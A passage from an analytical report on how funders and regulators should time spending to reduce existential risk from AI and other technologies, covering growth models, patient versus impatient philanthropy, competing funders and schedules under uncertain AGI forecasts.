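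"Optimal" here means best for a planner who weighs consumption against safety and discounts the future by 2% a year, rather than trying to maximise survival. Early on, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises by 2% a year. After about another 25 years the planner begins to cut consumption, and the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 170 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. The planner spends nothing early on because of the formula they chose. If the first dollar spent on safety were extremely effective, the planner would start sooner, but the long-run path would be the same.

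Why does a planner who discounts the future end up buying so much safety? The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1.5, the value used in the simulation, doubling consumption makes an extra dollar worth about a third as much. Once the planner spends on safety, the benefit of a small percentage rise in consumption has to equal the harm from the extra risk:

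C^(1−γ) = β × h × the value of civilisation's future.

If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as consumption grows, while the value of the future approaches a fixed level. The hazard therefore has to keep falling, and it falls fast enough to keep cumulative hazard finite. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is again certain eventually.

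Society can afford safety in all three cases, but the cases differ in whether a planner who discounts the future is willing to pay for it. A planner who cared only about long-run survival could cut consumption fast enough at any value of γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on economic studies that put γ above 1, but those studies measure how people respond to ordinary gains in income, and the model applies their estimates to societies many times richer than today's.

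Long-run survival also requires technology to keep growing. If it stopped, the hazard would stay above zero for ever, because society would never become rich enough to remove it. The growth must also be fast enough, which with the simulation's numbers means faster than the fifth power of time.

### Why growing wealth favours later spending

Gan's model and the growth models both weigh the value of lower risk against the value of what people give up for it. Gan's model favours early safety research, while the growth models favour a rising safety share, because they differ in how the sacrifice changes as society gets richer. Giving up a fixed share of output lowers well-being by an amount proportional to A^(1−γ), where A is potential consumption. Gan's square-root formula for customer services corresponds to γ = 0.5, so the loss grows with A and is smallest early on. At γ = 1.5, the loss halves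 when potential consumption quadruples, so a richer society can more easily give up consumption for safety.

The growth model also differs from Gan's in that the danger never ends. Safety policy in the growth model works only while it is in force, so the planner gains nothing by building up protection in advance.

A funder who cares about the long run need not wait just because the share society spends on safety rises over time. The planner spends little at first because it discounts the future heavily and people are still relatively poor, but a longtermist funder may not share that discount rate. If society will later make itself safe, complementarity makes present safety more valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that reducing risk during a time of perils has massive long-term consequences.

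### Competition between states

The growth models assume one planner acting for everyone. The researcher Carl Shulman, whose criticism *Book Review* summarises, thinks this assumption leaves out most of the problem. A world that weighed consumption against danger as a single actor would have prepared properly for COVID-19 after earlier coronavirus outbreaks, and it would have no arms races. Shulman also argues that states may keep taking global risks however rich they become, if they fear that a rival will conquer them. In that case, improving cooperation may be more useful than waiting for growth.

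Trammell replied that impatience may be a larger obstacle than poor coordination between countries. If the United States valued people in other countries as much as its own people, its willingness to pay for safety might rise about tenfold. If it stopped discounting the future, the increase would be many times larger. Shulman answered that caring more about the future can make rivalry worse, because it also raises the value of controlling that future.

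A recent model of AI races supports part of each position. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, finds that if racing makes competitors richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop. But they often invest less in safety than a single planner would. Trust between them helps, and so does a large lead for one competitor, who can then be careful and still win.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that policy failures could overturn their result. In their example, the hazard is technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls on a fixed timetable, in proportion to 1/(1+t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1+t, cumulative hazard is finite. If it grows like (1+t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain under the same policy timetable. Whether a safety programme on a fixed schedule is adequate can therefore depend on how fast technology advances.

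Society may also be unable to adjust its policy at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that the values of a transformative AI could become locked in before people notice that rising consumption is increasing the risk. People might then never take the measures that produce the downward half of the curve.

### Risk from rapid change

According to *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, the Kuznets curve is the best argument for a time of perils. But Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend directly on the level of technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the criticism.

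It does not cover danger from the act of developing something new, such as an experiment that goes wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also test a hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. With policy fixed, doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology. The yearly hazard doubles if ζ is 1, which leaves the total hazard unchanged, and quadruples if ζ is 2, which doubles the total.

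Optimal policy makes faster progress less dangerous in their model, because society responds by taking more precautions. Once those precautions have begun, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 with the simulation's numbers. But this result assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments. That is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory must buy for itself.

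The December 2025 version gives more weight to this danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, faster growth increases the danger from development if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. But the safest growth rate stays above zero as long as existing technology carries some risk. 2PM takes this as an argument against slowing down, but the safest growth rate can be positive and still be lower than today's.

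One commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft started from Ord's estimate of about a 19% risk from human causes over the next century and thought that halting growth might lower it to between 0.3% and 4%. Someone pointed out in reply that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies that do not exist yet. If the present hazard is 1% a century and comes mostly from sources such as existing nuclear weapons, stopping research might lower it only to 0.8%. Humanity could then expect to last 12,500 years but would have no chance of lasting for ever.

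The simulation's timescale is also a problem. It begins in 1949, and its planner makes no sacrifices for safety until about 2049, later than Ord's median date for transformative AI. Another participant in the discussion made a similar point about faster growth, which raises risk at first in Aschenbrenner's model and lowers it later. If AI determines humanity's fate within 50 to 100 years, the later reduction in risk may never happen.

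## When other people are spending too

The growth models and Cook and Corlouer's model each have a single decision-maker, but most real funders control only a small part of the money spent on a problem. A funder that knows the best schedule for total spending still needs some idea of what everyone else will spend before it can choose its own schedule.

### Filling the gap that others leave

Suppose that protection in each of two decades equals the square root of total spending in that decade, in millions of dollars, and that unspent money earns no interest. A large funder has committed to spending $70 million in the first decade and $30 million in the second. A small funder has $20 million.

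| Small funder's plan | Total spending in each decade | Protection the small funder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the first decade | $90m, then $30m | 1.12 |
| Half in each decade | $80m, then $40m | 1.43 |
| Everything in the second decade | $70m, then $50m | 1.59 |

The small funder does best by spending nothing in the first decade and everything in the second, because concentrating its spending this way makes the combined total more even. If the large funder had planned to spend $30 million in the first decade and $70 million in the second, the small funder should have spent everything in the first. It would have a reason to spend in both decades only if it had more than $40 million, the difference between the large funder's spending in the two decades.

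Trammell gives a similar rule in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Donors should save everything if they think donors as a whole are spending too fast, and spend everything if they think the total is too low. When COVID-19 arrived shortly after the recording, Trammell saw little reason for patient donors to spend on it, because governments and less patient donors were already willing to pay.

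Timing can matter much more to a small funder than to one who owns all the money. In the earlier 20-year example with 5% interest and a returns exponent of 0.5, the best schedule gained a sole funder only 4.2% over equal yearly payments, because returns at a better date fall as the funder moves money to it. Suppose instead that a $1 billion funder makes the equal payments and someone else has $1 million. The smaller fund can't noticeably affect returns at any date, so the protection it buys is almost proportional to what it spends. Its owner gets 72% more protection by holding the money until the end than by making equal payments, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. Yet this raises total protection by less than 0.04%, so it barely changes humanity's chance of survival.

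The small funder also has to predict other people's spending, which is difficult. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes how the effective altruism community was just getting used to having far more money when FTX collapsed in 2022. Anyone who had spent all their money early that year, expecting FTX's founder to pay for later work, would have had nothing left when the shortage came. If the large gifts now expected from the AI industry arrive, a donor who saves for a future shortage could end up having saved too much.

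### Patient and impatient funders

The two-decade example took the large funder's schedule as given. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, asks what happens when funders choose different schedules because some care more about the future than others. Each has a fixed budget for the same public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. The benefit in any year depends only on that year's total spending, with diminishing returns. Funders can invest what they do not spend, and the need for spending never ends. A funder who cares less about the future has a higher discount rate, the yearly rate at which it gives later benefits less weight.

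A simple version with logarithmic returns, using numbers calculated for this report, shows how this works. Two funders each have $1 billion and earn 5% interest. The impatient funder discounts the future by 5% a year and the patient one by 1%.

With logarithmic returns, a funder acting alone spends a share of its capital each year equal to its discount rate. The impatient funder would therefore spend $50 million a year indefinitely. Because this spending is constant, an extra dollar does the same good in any year. The patient funder's money grows by 5% a year, and it discounts future good by only 1% a year. Waiting therefore raises the value of its dollar by about 4% a year, so it invests everything.

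The impatient funder can now stop saving for the distant future, because someone else will pay for it.

| Situation | Impatient funder spends | Its money runs out | Patient funder starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient funder alone | $50m a year | Never | – |
| Both commit to schedules at once | $60m a year | Year 36 | $60m a year |
| Impatient funder commits first | $72m a year | Year 24 | $32m a year |

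Once the patient funder starts, its spending rises by 4% a year. In the last row, the impatient funder deliberately spends all its money early. The patient funder would have preferred to wait longer, but it starts then because nobody else is spending. Trammell calls this the impatient funder's "first-mover advantage".

The next table shows how much the patient funder gains by saving first, depending on its share of the two funders' combined money. The gain is how much more good its fund does, at its own 1% discount rate, than if it spent a fixed percentage of its capital each year. Both funders commit at the same time.

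| Patient funder's share of the money | Years of saving | Good done compared with spending 5% a year | Compared with spending 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 77 | 18 times | 3.2 times |
| 1% | 124 | 115 times | 7 times |

The gain keeps growing as the patient funder's share of the money shrinks. Trammell proves that it typically has no upper limit, even when the alternative is a discount rate between those of the two funders. A very small patient funder would give up almost its whole budget to avoid spending at the higher rate. In the example, if a funder with 10% of the money kept less than a millionth of its fund and left it alone for about 360 years, it would do as much good as by spending 5% of the whole fund every year.

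That last figure shows how much the result depends on centuries of undisturbed growth. Over 12 years, the time from March 2026 to Ord's median date for transformative AI, a gain of 4% a year makes a dollar worth at most 1.6 times as much. Studies that compare whole strategies tend to find modest gains too. In *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, Irlam (2017) found that the best strategy beat a constant rate by 19 to 29%, depending on the cause, and called spending strategies "only moderately important". Trammell's gain is unlimited only if the fund is small, the horizon is long and other funders keep spending at a rate the small funder thinks is wrong.

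Different forecasts can have the same effect as different degrees of patience. Suppose most funders of AI safety followed the spending schedule implied by Kokotajlo's forecast, leaving little money for the 2030s. A funder who believed Ord's later forecast would then expect a dollar held until January 2033 to do about 1.9 times as much good as a dollar spent in March 2026, even after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. If everyone believed Ord's forecast and spent accordingly, this advantage would disappear.

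### Trading across time

When both funders commit at once, both do worse than they could. If the impatient funder delayed a little of its early spending and the patient funder brought forward a little of its late spending, each would lose almost nothing by its own standards from its own change, because its last dollar is equally valuable at every date when it spends. But each would gain from the other's change. Trammell finds that funders who can respond to each other over time have many possible outcomes, only some of which capture these gains.

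*Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* describes a trade that small donors could make. Bob, who wants to save, gives his yearly donation to Alice's preferred charities for some years. In later years Alice, who wants to spend now, puts her donations into Bob's preferred savings plan. Bob has to trust Alice to do this.

A rich enough patient funder could instead pay others to wait. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, finds that a patient funder often does best by investing everything until it can afford subsidies that bring total spending into line with the schedule it prefers.

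Taking turns has some experimental support. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv had people with different discount rates play repeated coordination games. The more impatient players got the higher payoffs first, and even small differences in patience made failures to coordinate significantly less common. But the players were choosing how to share payoffs over time, which is simpler than paying for something that both want.

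### When others cancel the effect

Other funders may also change their plans in response. In the two-decade example, the large funder might instead divide its $100 million freely and aim for equal total spending in each decade. If the small funder spends its $20 million in the first decade, the large funder spends $40 million then and $60 million later. If the small funder waits, the large funder does the reverse. Total spending is $60 million in each decade either way. The small funder's money still adds protection, but its timing makes no difference.

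In a similar result from finance, Muermann and Smetters (2019) show that donors can cancel out an endowment's investment choices by changing their own portfolios, which leaves the endowment with no best portfolio. The result assumes that donors give purely for their own satisfaction, which Muermann and Smetters call fairly unrealistic. It is probably just as rare for a funder to cancel out others' timing completely, since that funder must be large, know what others will do, want the same total and be able to move its own money easily.

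Governments can respond as well. In *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026), donors expect a public authority to adjust its budget in response to their gifts. If a foundation pays for disease monitoring this year, a health ministry might spend its money on something else and return to monitoring when the foundation leaves. In a 2026 strategy, the UK government said that philanthropy should complement public money and not replace it, but this doesn't stop a ministry from adjusting its budget.

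*Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* uses this kind of response as an argument for saving. A large funder with a low standard already pays for every project that a choosier donor would support. If the choosier donor pays for one of them, the large funder simply keeps its money, so the gift has no effect until the large funder runs out. This slightly overstates the case, because the large funder will probably spend the money it saves on another project, and the gift is then worth as much as that project. Saving is better only if that project is worse than what the donor could fund later. If both have the same values and beliefs, and the large funder is already on the best schedule, the donor has no reason to save more.

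People may also hold back because they expect others to pay. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* covers a public good that lasts, as safety research does. In theory and in laboratory experiments, contributors built it up too slowly and provided too little, whether or not they could take their contributions back. A donor who gives early to lasting protection may therefore fill a gap, although some of the gift will replace what others would have given.

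When an all-or-nothing project is near its funding threshold, one person's contribution can encourage more giving, because it brings completion closer and makes the next contribution more likely to matter. *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good* notes that equally patient contributors reinforce each other in this way. When some are more impatient than others, their responses depend on how much their patience differs.

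Others may also do so much that a funder's schedule hardly matters. Cook and Corlouer's model covers the AI risk community's combined money, research and influence, so its recommended spending rates of 5 to 35% of capital a year apply to the community as a whole. A small donor who accepts those rates and thinks the community is spending less than that should give everything now. But Cook and Corlouer concede that the model leaves out research by outsiders. If outsiders produce nine-tenths of the useful research, a schedule that gets 15% more research out of the community's money raises the total by only 1.5%.

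### The dispute over patient philanthropy

Patient philanthropy means saving for decades or centuries to give more later. Bouchard criticised it in December 2025, and Trammell replied. They were discussing global poverty, so only some of their arguments apply to existential risk.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, first considers what the recipients would want. A donor could invest $10 billion for a century and then give the proceeds to poor people, or give them the money now. Giving now would leave the recipients at least as well off, because they could make the same investment themselves. If they preferred to spend the money on food or medicine, that would probably help them more.

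Trammell answered that people tend to favour the present over their own future, and themselves over their descendants. A donor who cares equally about all of them should therefore be more patient than the recipients. Another commenter added that people who will be poor in a century mostly do not exist yet, and that money given to their ancestors would largely be gone by then. But poor people can sometimes earn higher returns than the stock market. A third participant said that trials of cash transfers found returns of at least 19% a year on metal roofs.

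Unlike cash, safety from existential risk cannot be handed to future people to use when they choose. Trammell's point about neglected descendants is stronger here, because most of the people who would lose from extinction have not been born. This does not mean donors should wait, since a catastrophe in the meantime would leave no descendants to help.

Bouchard's second argument is that helping later may cost much more. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. Invested at 7% a year for a century, the same money would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the money would save only 1.16 million lives.

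Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal over a century. Waiting would save more lives if the later cost were below about $4.8 million. But *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* puts the long-run return on global shares at 5.2% after inflation, and at that rate the fund would save only about 212,000 lives. The same post favours waiting in a model of cash transfers, because the incomes of the world's poorest tenth have grown by only 2.62% a year. It adds that no equally simple model exists for the cost of reducing existential risk.

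Future societies may also pay for their own safety, as they do in the growth models. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell considers a two-thirds chance that later giving makes a patient fund worthless. That would cut the fund's expected value to a third, but he thinks the fund's growth could outweigh the loss. With a gain of 4% a year, a dollar's value rises about 22-fold over 77 years, which is enough to make up for the cut, but 12 years would be too short.

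The fund may not last. Trammell looked briefly at foundations and other institutions designed to last, and very tentatively estimated that they lose their money or abandon their original purpose at a rate of 0.5% a year. At that rate, a fund has a 68% chance of lasting 77 years. The rate would have to exceed 4% a year to cancel the gain from waiting in the two-funder example.

The rate could be much higher for a fund that succeeds, because a very large fund is a more tempting target. Islamic charitable endowments, called waqfs, came to own more than a tenth of some economies, and Trammell says that expropriation or the First World War eventually ended them. Bouchard thinks there is about a 100% chance that governments would outlaw patient funds that grew so powerful, and that they would be right to, because such funds would threaten democracy. A milder law could require every fund to pay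 out 5% a year, as US private foundations already must. In the two-funder example, a patient funder with 10% of the money would then do about 94% less good than it could have done.

Bouchard also objects that nobody can estimate many of these numbers, so no calculation can justify locking money away for a century. Trammell replied that the case for patience does not depend on waiting exactly 100 years and allows for a significant yearly risk of losing the money. He thought the practical objections probably did not outweigh people's neglect of the future, but accepted that they might.

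AI is Trammell's main exception. He told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has an important and fleeting opportunity to spend now. If it were more than about ten years away, he thought the choice between spending and waiting would be unclear. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* sets a much later date, and would almost certainly favour slower spending only if AGI were less likely than not to arrive this century.

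## Choosing a schedule when the model is uncertain

Trammell's advice on AI depends on whether transformative AI is more than about ten years away, which nobody knows. Most of the schedules discussed so far are likewise best for one forecast, one rate of return or one view of how safety research works. A funder has to choose a schedule before finding out which assumptions are right, and a schedule that closely fits the wrong ones can do worse than steady spending.

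### Two worlds that call for opposite schedules

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend over two decades, and unspent money earns no interest. Without spending, the hazard rate is 2.5% a year, so cumulative hazard is 0.5. Safety work is three times as effective in one decade as in the other. In the "early" world, the better decade is the first, perhaps because influence over AI developers soon becomes expensive. In the "late" world, it is the second, perhaps because better tools arrive. The reduction in cumulative hazard grows with the square root of spending in each decade, and $50 million removes 0.15 in the better decade and 0.05 in the worse one.

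With a returns exponent of 0.5, work that is three times as effective should get nine times the money. The best schedule for the early world is therefore $90 million in the first decade and $10 million in the second, and the best for the late world is the reverse. The table gives the chance of surviving both decades.

| Schedule | Early world | Late world | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
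| $90m, then $10m | 75.9% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| $50m, then $50m | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| $10m, then $90m | 69.4% | 75.9% | 72.6% |

An optimised schedule does 1.8 percentage points better than the steady one in the world it was designed for and 4.7 points worse in the other. At even odds, the steady schedule is the best possible split. The $90 million and $10 million split does better than steady spending only if the funder is more than about 73% sure of the early world.

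A funder who thinks one world is more likely should plan for the average effectiveness of each decade. At 60% confidence in the early world, the averages are 2.2 for the first decade and 1.8 for the second, and the funder should spend about $60 million in the first decade. At 75% confidence, that amount rises to about $74 million. These schedules give only 0.5% and 3% more expected protection than steady spending.

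Uncertainty favours the steady schedule here because the funder does not know which decade is better. If the funder instead knew that the first decade was better, but not whether it was two or three times as good, the best plan would be to spend about $86 million in it. Steady spending would give 8% less protection on average than that plan.

### The cost of a wrong AGI forecast

The same problem arises with AGI forecasts. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the Cook and Corlouer model to compare a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). Cook worked out the best schedule for each and asked how much a funder would gain by switching to the right one.

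If a funder was almost certain of the medium forecast and then became almost certain of the short one, changing its schedule to match would raise its score (roughly the chance that AGI goes well) by 40%. So a schedule built for the medium forecast achieves only about 71% of the best possible score if the short one is right. If the funder's belief changed in the opposite direction, changing schedule would raise the score by 20%, so a schedule built for the short forecast achieves about 83% of the best possible if the medium one is right.

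These losses are about as large as the gains from optimising. It is unclear which mistake is worse. The figures of 40% and 20% imply that expecting AGI too late is worse, but Cook finds greater gains, when discussing the wider results, for people who start out very confident that AGI is near. A caption in the same post also gives 35% where the summary gives 40%.

Small changes in a funder's confidence matter much less than large ones. Cook found little or no gain when confidence in the short forecast moved by less than ten percentage points, and very little from a move between 40% and 60%. A funder who already gives both forecasts serious weight therefore has little to gain from refining the odds. Better forecasting helps most when a funder is nearly certain and may be wrong. Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts still differ about as much as Cook's two did.

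### One spending rate for many possible worlds

In November 2022, Cook followed up Cook and Corlouer's paper with a Monte Carlo simulation that treats nearly all the inputs as uncertain at once. It draws them at random many times and tests each spending rule on all the draws. The return on investments also varies at random, so the fund can lose money. The simulation divides spending evenly between research and influence.

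The best rules with a permanently fixed spending rate spent 4 to 6% of capital a year. Cook also tried rules that change the rate once, in 2030. The best of these spent about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards.

These rates are much lower than most of the earlier ones, which ranged from 5 to 35% for this decade. One likely reason is that a fixed rate has to work whether AGI comes early or late. A rate of 25% a year might suit a 2030 median, but it would leave only about 1% of the fund's value unspent by 2040, compared with 41% at a 5% rate. Another reason is that the simulation lets the funder spend some of its remaining money after a warning that AGI is near. Cook expected the best rates to be higher without that option.

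The two-stage rule is only slightly front-loaded. Because small departures from the best schedule usually make little difference, dropping from 8% to 6% is probably only slightly better than a fixed rate of about 6%. Cook also tested rules with four stages but warned readers not to take the result too seriously.

All of these results are preliminary. Cook used few samples and said that more would make them more reliable. The inputs date from 2022, and AGI forecasts have since become shorter, which would probably raise the best fixed rate. The simulation still supports the general conclusion that a funder who doubts the inputs should choose a less extreme schedule than the best one for any single set of inputs.

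### Committing before the technology is known

An AI laboratory's regulator faces a similar choice, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. Gan tests how much this ignorance worsens the outcome by considering 13 ways safety research might work. For example, it might be a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive as in the baseline, or half of its early knowledge might become useless. In some versions, danger continues after the 18-month period, and in three, safety research also advances capability.

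The regulator must choose one set of constant compute shares before learning which of the 13 versions is true. The shares must meet the limits on lost customer service and delay in every version. Gan measures each choice by its regret, which is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best constant shares for the version that turns out to be true. The regulator picks the shares whose largest regret across the 13 versions is smallest, and does not need to estimate how likely each version is.

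At the main service budget, the chosen rule gives 50% of compute to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. The table shows the results in Gan's lead case, in which customers can immediately use any compute freed when capability research ends.

| How safety research works | Risk under the fixed rule | Risk under the best constant rule for that version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 58.1% |
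| A quarter as productive | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| One and a half times as productive | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| Danger continues in full after 18 months | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Safety work also advances capability | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| The same, and learning grows with total compute | 36.2% | 30.3% |

The risk varies greatly across the first four rows, but the best constant rule is the same in each. Across all the budgets Gan considers, the fixed rule is within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice in the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability. In these versions, a regulator can badly misjudge how much risk remains and still choose almost the right shares.

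This is because a constant rule costs customers the same amount in all ten versions, so the regulator knows in advance which rules it can afford. The order of those rules from safest to most dangerous hardly changes between versions. When Gan varied other assumptions, such as the length of the period, the largest regret in these ten versions rose to 1.13 points, which is still small.

Gan compares the fixed rule only with other constant rules, so this result does not show that constant spending is nearly as good as varying it. In the baseline version, the fixed rule has zero regret, but the best twelve-step schedule would reduce the risk to 51.0%, about seven percentage points lower. Keeping the shares constant therefore raises the risk much more than the regulator's ignorance of the technology does, which adds almost nothing here. Front-loading is the right direction in most of the 13 versions,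 so a front-loaded schedule might also do well without knowledge of the technology, but Gan did not test one.

Uncertainty about the model causes more regret when safety work advances capability. In those versions, each unit of safety compute also contributes as much to capability research as a fifth of a unit used directly for that research. Better models then reach customers sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose. A regulator who knew this could give safety more compute within the same budget, but one who doesn't must choose a rule that stays within budget even without the benefit, and so leaves part of the budget unused. The largest regret in the lead case is 5.90 points, and it rises to 7.78 at the largest budget.

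Some facts are therefore much more useful to the regulator than others. Learning whether safety work advances capability would cut the largest regret in the lead case from 5.90 points to zero. That regret would stay at 5.90 if the regulator instead learned whether safety research is unusually weak, because it would choose the same shares anyway.

### Revising the schedule as news arrives

A funder can spend some money now and schedule the rest when it knows more. The value of waiting is how much better the later decision turns out on average, minus the protection lost in the meantime.

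Free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits this theorem to a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Its conditions include that getting the information involves no loss and that the decision does not affect which world is the true one. A funder who waits for information usually breaks the first condition, because people go unprotected in the meantime.

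The two-world example shows how much this matters. Suppose the funder expects to learn after five years which world it is in. It can ignore that information when it arrives, spend at a moderate rate until then, or spend nothing until then. The last column shows the results if the funder never finds out.

| Plan | Chance of survival, news in year 5 | Chance of survival, no news |
|---|---|---|
| $50m in each decade, whatever happens | 74.1% | 74.1% |
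| $21m in the first five years, then adjust | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| Nothing for five years, then adjust | 73.5% | 72.2% |

Until the news arrives, the funder's best plan is to spend at close to the steady rate, which would be $25 million over the first five years. After the news, the funder spends another $64 million before the first decade ends in the early world, but only $4 million in the late world. If no news comes, the funder has lost almost nothing by being ready to adjust.

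Holding back all spending until the news arrives is worse than ignoring the news. The funder makes a better decision in year 5, but the five years without protection reduce the chance of survival by more than the better decision raises it. If the news never comes, waiting lowers the chance of survival by almost two percentage points.

Information is also worth less the later it comes. If the funder learned the truth at the start, the chance of survival would be 75.9%. If it learned the truth only after ten years, the information would be useless, because all the remaining money would go to the second decade in either world.

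*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds the same trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists are learning fast and the climate is changing slowly, but acting early is better when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

The case for flexibility is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw once it exists. People learn about its dangers both by developing it and by waiting. Holding back now lets them stop later if they learn that it is more dangerous than they thought. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit adapted to what people learn works well regardless of how the developer learns or what its goals are.

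They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature. The stronger systems built since then have not caused significant harm, and building them has taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. A pause then would have delayed some of this learning.

A schedule that responds to events can still do worse than a fixed one. In the companion paper, Gan compares a ceiling on monthly risk with rules that fix how a laboratory divides its compute. Under the fixed rules, development takes the same time regardless of how productive safety research is, but the risk varies. With a ceiling, the laboratory slows down until the risk is acceptable, so less productive safety research means a longer delay. A ceiling that delays development by 12 months at the expected productivity delays it by 25 months at half that productivity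 and by 52 months at a quarter.

Gan then tested the rules in ten versions of the technology, adjusting each rule to the version.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Fixed minimum shares for safety and customers | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| A pause, with the freed compute going to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | From a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24 |

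The ceiling has both the best and the worst result. It slows development only when the danger is already high, which may be too late to build the knowledge needed for later models. The other two rules move compute into safety research early and lower the risk in every version. But if safety research produced nothing, the fixed minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the laboratory would spend longer with each dangerous model.

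The difference from *Technology Speed Limits* is partly due to where the learning comes from. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator can get some information just by waiting, whereas in Gan's, most of the extra safety knowledge comes from research that the laboratory has to do first.

### Warnings that may never come

The most useful news for an AI safety funder would be a reliable warning that AGI is about to arrive, like the fire alarm in Cook and Corlouer's model. In the model, spending 10% of the remaining money after a short warning raised the score by 36%, and spending 20% after a long one raised it by 56%. In both cases, Cook and Corlouer assume that the warning is certain to come and is correct.

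These gains do not justify saving everything for the warning. A funder who saved everything and never got a warning would have bought no research or influence. In the model's runs without a warning, a funder with almost no money scores 0.031, compared with 0.317 for one with the standard $4 billion. That small remaining chance comes from research and influence that already existed in 2022, and from the possibility that AGI goes well without either. Even if the warning came, the funder would leave 80 to 90% of the money unspent.

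A modest reserve lowers the score much less. Having 10% less money lowers it by about 5%, so a 10% reserve would have roughly the same effect if no warning came. If the 36% gain is accurate, the reserve is worthwhile when the chance of a short warning is above about one in eight. A 20% reserve for a long warning lowers the score by about 11% if no warning comes, and is worthwhile when the chance of a long warning is above one in six. These are rough estimates, because the model has no separate reserve and the funder spends part of whatever is left.

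The chance of a warning needed to justify holding a reserve could be much higher. Trammell's objection about the units of money applies directly to spending after a warning, so the gains of 36% and 56% are unreliable. If a short warning raised the score by just 5%, the reserve would be worthwhile only if the warning were more likely than not. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could lead a funder to spend its reserve too soon.

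The possibility of a warning raises the best spending rate before it comes, probably in part because earlier research makes research during the warning period more productive. In the model, having twice as much research when the warning comes makes new research during that period 23% more productive.

We can only judge roughly how much late money could achieve. Besides the problem of access, Cook worried that people might panic and that developers might become wary of outsiders. But funders would also have a clearer idea of what AGI looks like, and they could carry out plans they had prepared earlier. Cook guessed that a warning would last about six months, with a 90% range of one month to two years, and that a funder might be able to spend anywhere from 1% to 50% of its money in time. Slow transactions and assets that are hard to sell lower that share, so a funder can raise it in advance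 by keeping some money in cash and agreeing with grantees on what they would do.
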